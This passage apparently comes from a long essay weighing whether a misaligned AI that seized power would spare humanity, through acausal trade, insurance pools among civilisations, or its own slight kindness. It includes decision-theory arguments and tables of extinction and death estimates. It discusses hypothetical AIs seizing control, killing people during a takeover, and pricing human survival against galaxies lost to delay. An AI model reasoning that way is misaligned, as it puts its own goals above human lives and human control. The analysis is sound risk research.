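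The competent half would have a strong selfish reason to leave the pool, because its members face a risk of only one in a billion. Even if they had to contribute only enough to cover a month's delay, staying would be worthwhile only if they valued their survival at more than 1.7% of a universe. The people in Greenblatt's example value it at 0.1%.

Matolcsi noticed that a similar arrangement between universes of different sizes would collapse, starting with the largest. Inhabitants of each universe might rescue people in smaller ones, hoping that those in a larger one would do the same for them. Once the inhabitants of the largest universe discovered that no larger one existed, charity would be their only reason to continue.

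### Whether to honour a deal made in ignorance

The pool therefore depends on whether an agent should keep to a deal it would have wanted before it learned the facts. Greenblatt's example is the counterfactual mugging, a standard problem in decision theory. In a typical version, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it gives the player $10,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have handed over $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks for the $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average, but now that the coin has landed tails, paying just loses $100.

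A civilisation that has learned that it is competent is in much the same position. Under updateless decision theory, it should pay, while an agent that considers only the future consequences of its choice would not.

Greenblatt replaced the coin with the 20th digit of pi, which the player could look up. He did this to address the objection that a coin could have landed either way, whereas the difficulty of aligning AI is a fixed fact. He thought the case was otherwise the same, and saw it as the sort of problem that updateless decision theory was meant to solve.

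Soares would pay in such cases, even without a prior commitment. He objects to what the pool asks members to ignore. He describes the predictor as someone who pays for a decision that doesn't depend on a certain fact. The player should accept if the payment is worth more than being able to use the fact. A late digit of pi has few other uses, so the player loses very little by ignoring it. But a civilisation's competence is closely tied to its ability to reason, and Soares thinks a competent one would have to decide without using the skills that would show it a better deal. He compares the offer to a contract that becomes void if anyone reads the fine print. Competent civilisations would suspect that the others were trying to fleece them, and Soares admits that "we kinda are".

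JamesFaville, another commenter, replied that people today wouldn't be the ones trading. They can't make their decisions depend on those of aliens, and can't rescue any. If humans succeed, their aligned AI will probably trade on their behalf, and it can do both. Faville saw no reason why this AI's ability to think should depend on how competent its makers had been. It could take account of all the physical facts about a civilisation's history and ignore only the further facts that determine whether such a civilisation succeeds, which would be much more like ignoring a digit of pi.

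We think this largely answers the point about the fine print, but it leaves open whether the winners would want to honour the deal. In a separate exchange with Wei Dai, Anthony DiGiovanni said he cares only about the real world and sees no independent reason for an agent to stay consistent with what its earlier self would have chosen. Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, is better off not paying once he is safely at the cash machine. Wei Dai was puzzled that someone who cared only about one real world would want to bind a later self who knows more about it. But he no longer fully endorses updateless decision theory, because too many of its problems remain open.

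Cooperation based on correlated decisions faces the same difficulty. In *Implications of ECL*, Lukas Finnveden warns that agents who follow evidential decision theory can influence only what they haven't yet learned about, so learning more can reduce their influence. A civilisation that already knows it has won can't treat its choice as evidence about whether anyone will rescue it. It can still treat the choice as evidence that other winners will pay, but that gives it a reason to pay only if it cares about the people they would save. Finnveden adds that such cooperation would lead an AI to spare humans only if somebody far away specifically valued the survival of civilisations like ours over other uses of the same resources.

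### Better uses for the premium

Even a civilisation that believes in insurance may not want to buy it from us. It could insure against its own rogues instead, as Soares suggested. He also suggests that aliens who want to help a random dead civilisation could recreate one in their own branch instead of trading with an AI to keep another alive. But like rebuilding Earth, this wouldn't prevent anyone's death.

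Soares thinks competent civilisations would do better to search for partners who can see them and base decisions on what they see. Humanity can only declare that it means well, without seeing who might be listening. If Faville is right, though, the aliens can deal with the aligned AI that humans would have built, even if humans never built it. They would value its promises in proportion to the chance that it would exist. At the 15% chance of success that Greenblatt attributes to Soares, those promises would be worth about a seventh as much, a tiny reduction compared with a factor of 2⁷⁵.

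A third worry is that alien members might buy the wrong thing. Soares doubts that they would know what humans want. They might, for example, have the AI give each person freedom and a budget of wishes in a way that many people wouldn't survive. Matolcsi's request to leave people alone on Earth would be harder to misread.

### How many members would win

Soares's remaining objection is that nearly every civilisation in the pool is doomed. Much of his expectation that humans will die comes from worlds where dath ilan could align its AI and Earth comes nowhere near doing so. If so, pooling with aliens who seem about as competent as us is hardly better than pooling with all the human branches of the past 12,000 years.

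Greenblatt asked him to consider all the civilisations that would seem to him about as competent as ours. Their fates may be highly correlated, but it would be very unlikely for more than 99.9% of them to lose control. Even in the worst tenth of cases, where the facts about alignment are bad, Greenblatt expects more than 0.1% to keep control, and he guesses, without much thought, that 30% would. He assumes that the civilisations with the most measure aren't also much more likely to fail.

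If 0.1% win and each contributes a thousandth of its resources, each losing AI is offered

0.001 × 0.001 / 0.999 ≈ 10⁻⁶

or one part in a million of a universe. That is 5,000 times what a patient AI with no rivals loses from a year's delay, and 100 times Matolcsi's upper estimate. It would also persuade a very slightly impatient AI to wait a month, but not one that discounts at 10% a year or is in a race.

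Soares used less generous figures when he summarised the pool. He supposed that members contribute a millionth, that one in a thousand wins, and that the AI charges a thousand times more because of the distance, the transaction fees and competing offers. Humans then get a trillionth of a universe, which is about what a patient AI loses by pausing for two days to scan everyone's mind. The table compares our results for each case.

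| Case | Members that win | Contribution | Offered to each losing AI | As a multiple of a month's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess for the worst tenth of cases | 30% | 1 in 1,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 26 million |
| Greenblatt's lower limit for those cases | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 60,000 |
| Evolved life, with no pool | 1% | 1 in a million | 10⁻⁸ | 600 |
| Competent half leaves the pool | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 |
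| Soares's summary | 0.1% | 1 in a million | 10⁻¹², after the AI's markup | 0.06 |

The contribution of a thousandth may be too high if members can't check what the others would have done and must rely on correlated decisions. Finnveden guesses that his choices are at least 10% as much evidence about the choices of people who don't share his values as about the choices of people who do. That figure is for humans, and he would be surprised if this kind of reasoning justified giving the values of random aliens more than half the weight of our own. If we use 10% as a rough guide for aliens too, joining the pool is a tenth as likely to bring a rescue, so a member should contribute only a tenth as much. At Greenblatt's lower limit, each AI would then be offered 10⁻⁷, which is still 6,000 times what it loses from a month's delay.

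These discounts matter much less than the share of members that succeed. If each successful member contributes a thousandth, the pool can cover a month's delay as long as at least about one in 59 million members succeeds. Soares's objection therefore works against a patient AI only if failures are, as he puts it, "hypercorrelated". Neither he nor Greenblatt has evidence about how alien civilisations fare, and the 0.1% share is a guess about what would be surprising.

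### Choosing a plan by lot

Civilisations might be able to make their failures less alike. *Even if we lose, we win* proposes that alignment researchers, or a large group of them, use a quantum random number to choose one plan and then all pursue it, so that different branches try different plans. A pool of civilisations could use the same method.

Suppose there are ten plans for aligning AI and only one works. Every civilisation in the pool has the same favourite, which has a 50% chance of being the right one. If they all follow it, they all survive or all die. Now suppose each civilisation chooses its plan at random, with a one in 100,000 chance of picking each of the other nine plans and otherwise following the favourite. If the favourite is wrong, one civilisation in 100,000 still aligns its AI. By giving up a thousandth of their resources, these civilisations can offer each misaligned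 AI one part in 100 million, the same as in the estimate for evolved life. On these assumptions, the pool can save everyone whichever plan works, and each civilisation's chance of controlling its own AI falls only from 50% to 49.996%.

The gain is large because the lottery makes different branches try different plans. Nobody knows which plan works, but it is the same one in every branch, so some branches should draw it, and even a very small share of winners can compensate a patient AI. But each civilisation has to be able to carry out the plan it draws. If Soares is right that civilisations like ours are nowhere near competent enough, nearly all of them will fail even with the right plan.

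## From a low price to a probability of survival

Even if sparing people takes very little of the AI's resources, someone still has to compensate it, and people have to live through the takeover to benefit. Greenblatt estimated the probability of this in his September 2025 notes for Redwood Research, and others have responded with their own estimates, but all of them are guesses. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and doesn't think people should act very differently if a takeover would kill 90% of humanity instead of 25%.

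### Greenblatt's 70%

Greenblatt's figures are all conditional on misaligned AIs having seized effectively all power. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would then have at least a small motive to keep people alive. They might care about people slightly, or others might offer them resources in exchange for sparing people, including humans in other branches and aliens the AIs expect to meet. He allows that nearly all of these potential trading partners may have better uses for their resources, but thinks a few would be enough.

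He puts the chance that a small motive isn't enough at around 20%. The AI might be impatient or in a race, or it might simply never get round to helping. People and organisations are bad at pursuing tiny, cheap priorities that have nothing to do with their other work, though Greenblatt thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might manage better. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore

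0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

which he rounds to 70%.

He then allows for perhaps a 30% chance that the AI has a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of its resources, which would probably overcome the obstacles. He therefore lowers the 20% to 15%, which by our calculation leaves a 28% chance that people go unprotected. He also allows for the possibility that some AIs may not want to expand quickly, and ends up with about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

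### Deaths that payment would not prevent

Greenblatt adds two other causes of death. He defines extinction as the takeover leading to the death of every human in this universe within 300 years.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction die, including the extinction cases |
| The AI wants to kill people, or to change them in ways that amount to killing them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
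| The takeover itself, if industrial expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

The chances of extinction add up to about 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points. He therefore estimates that an AI takeover would kill about half of humanity on average.

A small payment would mainly prevent deaths from industrial expansion. If it prevented all of them, we calculate that the chance of extinction would fall to about 9%, but around 30% of people would still die on average.

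Payment gives an AI little reason not to kill people during its takeover, because it then has a whole universe at stake. Suppose winners with a 10% share spend one ten-millionth of their resources, which is Matolcsi's budget. Each AI can then expect about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ of a universe for sparing people. It should accept only if killing them would raise its chance of winning by less than one in 90 million. Even if the winners spent a thousandth of their resources, the limit would be about one in 9,000.

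Whether mass killing would help an AI win is a separate question. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill more people, because they would find it harder to take control by other means. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many, and the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that one of them would gain from starting a pandemic. But an AI might need human allies for a while, and Greenblatt was moderately persuaded by the observation that human coups usually kill only a small part of the population.

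Several readers objected that coup leaders spare people because they want someone to rule, while an AI doesn't. Greenblatt conceded that killing indiscriminately might help an AI more than it helps a human plotter, but answered that an AI can often gain power gradually, and that mass killing along the way would provoke a stronger response. Another reader feared that an AI would start a nuclear war as the quickest way to take control. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

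### How much of the estimate depends on trade

The 85% combines the AI's own kindness with every kind of trade. In forum comments on Redwood Research's copy of the argument, Greenblatt first attributed perhaps 60% of that figure to trade and 40% to kindness. He later estimated the two separately, and put the chance at 35% that an AI would care enough to spend more than one part in 10 billion of its resources on keeping people alive, which would cover a six-month delay at Ord's rate. He put the chance at 75% that trade would give it a reason to spend that much, provided it cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for some other outcome.

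If the two are independent, the chance that at least one holds is

1 − 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.84

which is almost his original 85%. But this takes the two conditions on trade for granted. If they hold only half the time, we get 59%, and after Greenblatt's 20% deduction for motives that aren't enough, 48% instead of 70%. With no trade at all, the result is 28%. Greenblatt also agreed that the two are correlated, because learning that people wouldn't want to rescue strangers would make him less hopeful about both. By then he had become more pessimistic, and put the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity at about 35%.

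The commenter Greenblatt was answering thought the chance that trade would save humanity was well under 50%, and would have put it below 1% if not for doubt about the whole model. Some buyers might want living humans, but others might prefer a pristine stored copy or a zoo. The commenter thought aliens were unlikely to want the same thing as people now alive. Greenblatt replied that it would be rather surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that typical humans considered about as bad as death.

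A reader on Redwood Research's site gave humanity about a 1% chance of surviving through the AI's own kindness, 1% through trade with human branches, and 5 to 10% through aliens, either because the AI trades with them acausally or because it keeps people in case it meets them. The figure for human branches is low because the reader expects that if humanity dies, it dies in nearly every branch, leaving too few survivors to bargain. But a patient AI's price is so low that survivors could meet it unless they were very few. The reader also doubts that aliens would care about humans in particular, rather than accept a trillion happy beings elsewhere as a replacement.

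The 2024 discussion produced two estimates for the insurance pool. JamesFaville guessed that humanity had a 30% chance of surviving "to a substantial extent" through some such trade, if it didn't survive in a way that took fewer resources. He gave another 15% to something like evidential cooperation, and 10% to schemes that resemble it less closely. Among other things, he doubted whether AIs built on Earth would tend to adopt updateless decision theory.

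Greenblatt's "wild guess" in that discussion was that insurance had a 35% chance of mattering given his own views about the risk of takeover, and a 20% chance given Soares's. He thought kindness was more likely than insurance to save people. This is consistent with the weight he later put on trade, because the kindness discussed in 2024 included that of outsiders who would buy humanity's survival out of concern for it, and he counted those purchases as trade in his 2025 figures.

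| Estimate | What would happen | What it assumes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 notes | The AI has a small motive to spare people, from any source, and it is enough | A takeover | About 70% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 comments | Trade gives the AI a reason to spend one part in 10 billion on people | The AI cares about acausal trade and nobody outbids the payers | 75% |
| Reader on Redwood Research's site | The AI cares about keeping people because of trade with human branches | A takeover | 1% |
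| Same reader | The AI cares about keeping people because of aliens | A takeover | 5–10% |
| JamesFaville | Humanity substantially survives through insurance | A misaligned AI, and no cheaper route to survival | 30% |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | Insurance makes a difference | Kindness has not already paid for most of what insurance could buy | 35%, or 20% on Soares's views |

The 30% and the 1% therefore conflict less than they seem to, since the insurance pool includes aliens and the 1% doesn't. The 30% also applies only where routes that need fewer resources have failed. If an AI's own kindness saved people 28% of the time, as in our calculation without trade, insurance would add about 22 percentage points.

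General forecasts of AI risk measure something different. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026) gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. This isn't a 20% chance of extinction, because an AI that wants people gone may still leave them alone as part of a trade. The estimate also doesn't assume a takeover, unlike Greenblatt's figures.

### Whether a slight motive is enough

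The sharpest disagreement with Greenblatt's arithmetic is over his 20% chance that small motives fail. The reader who compared people to cheap apples thought that small motives fail by default and that an AI would need some special feature to act on them. If they failed 80% of the time instead, Greenblatt's 70% would fall to 17%.

The same reader offered a toy model in which an AI chooses among options at random but favours those it values more. If it can preserve Earth in a single step, it will sometimes do so. If preserving Earth takes many steps, it could switch to something better at each one. With a 10% chance of continuing at each of ten steps, it would finish the plan once in 10 billion attempts. Another commenter pointed out that an AI might care slightly about a vast number of things, and that the galaxies lost to delay could be worth more to it than the small share it would give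 to people.

The reader on Redwood Research's site unintentionally illustrated the problem with an AI that loses one unit of value for every human it kills and gains 1,000 units from every star it uses. The AI would lose eight billion units by killing eight billion people, far more than the Sun is worth to it, so the reader concludes that it would slow its expansion to spare them. But it would gain eight billion units from only eight million stars. At Ord's rate of three galaxies a year, we calculate that this AI would wait about 14 minutes.

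Greenblatt's estimate relies on caring that scales with an agent's resources. He uses the term "slight preference" for caring that doesn't scale, and agrees that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep humans. His critic replied that caring that scales fits humans but is a poor fit for generic agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards).

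The objection therefore weakens Greenblatt's 35% estimate for kindness much more than his 75% estimate for trade. In a trade, it applies to the winners instead, because a slight preference for saving strangers would not make them give up billions of stars for each Earth.

### Few deaths or near-total extinction

John Clark Levin, who responded to Greenblatt in 2026, expects AI to kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone. Levin gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of humanity and an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%. The remaining 29% covers extinction and the survival of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo.

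One of his reasons is that people would resist desperately if the oceans were about to boil, and either they would win or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. Defences also tend to fail all at once. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and then deaths can rise more than tenfold. Levin also compares AI takeovers to airliner crashes. About half of the crashes that kill anyone kill everybody on board, and few kill around half of the passengers.

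These are good reasons to doubt that an AI would kill half of humanity and then stop. They are weaker reasons to reject Greenblatt's averages, since an average of 35% deaths could come from a mix of worlds where almost everyone dies and worlds where almost no one does. But resistance makes people more dangerous to the AI just when it would have to start sparing them, and a patient AI's price is low only if that danger is almost zero.

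Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh how many galaxies it stood to lose. When current AIs defy people, he says, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or deliberately malicious persona. An AI in that state might kill everyone even if it lost a great deal by doing so, and no offer from another branch would influence it.

Levin puts expected deaths at around 89% given a takeover, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. We can reproduce his figure by treating the 29% and the 8% as the only takeovers and assuming that half of humanity dies in the 8%:

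(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / 0.37 = 0.89

This leaves out any takeover in which nearly everyone lives, the outcome the winners would be trading for. If a tenth of Levin's 63% were such takeovers, expected deaths would fall to 76%. If a third were, expected deaths would fall to 57%, close to Greenblatt's estimate.
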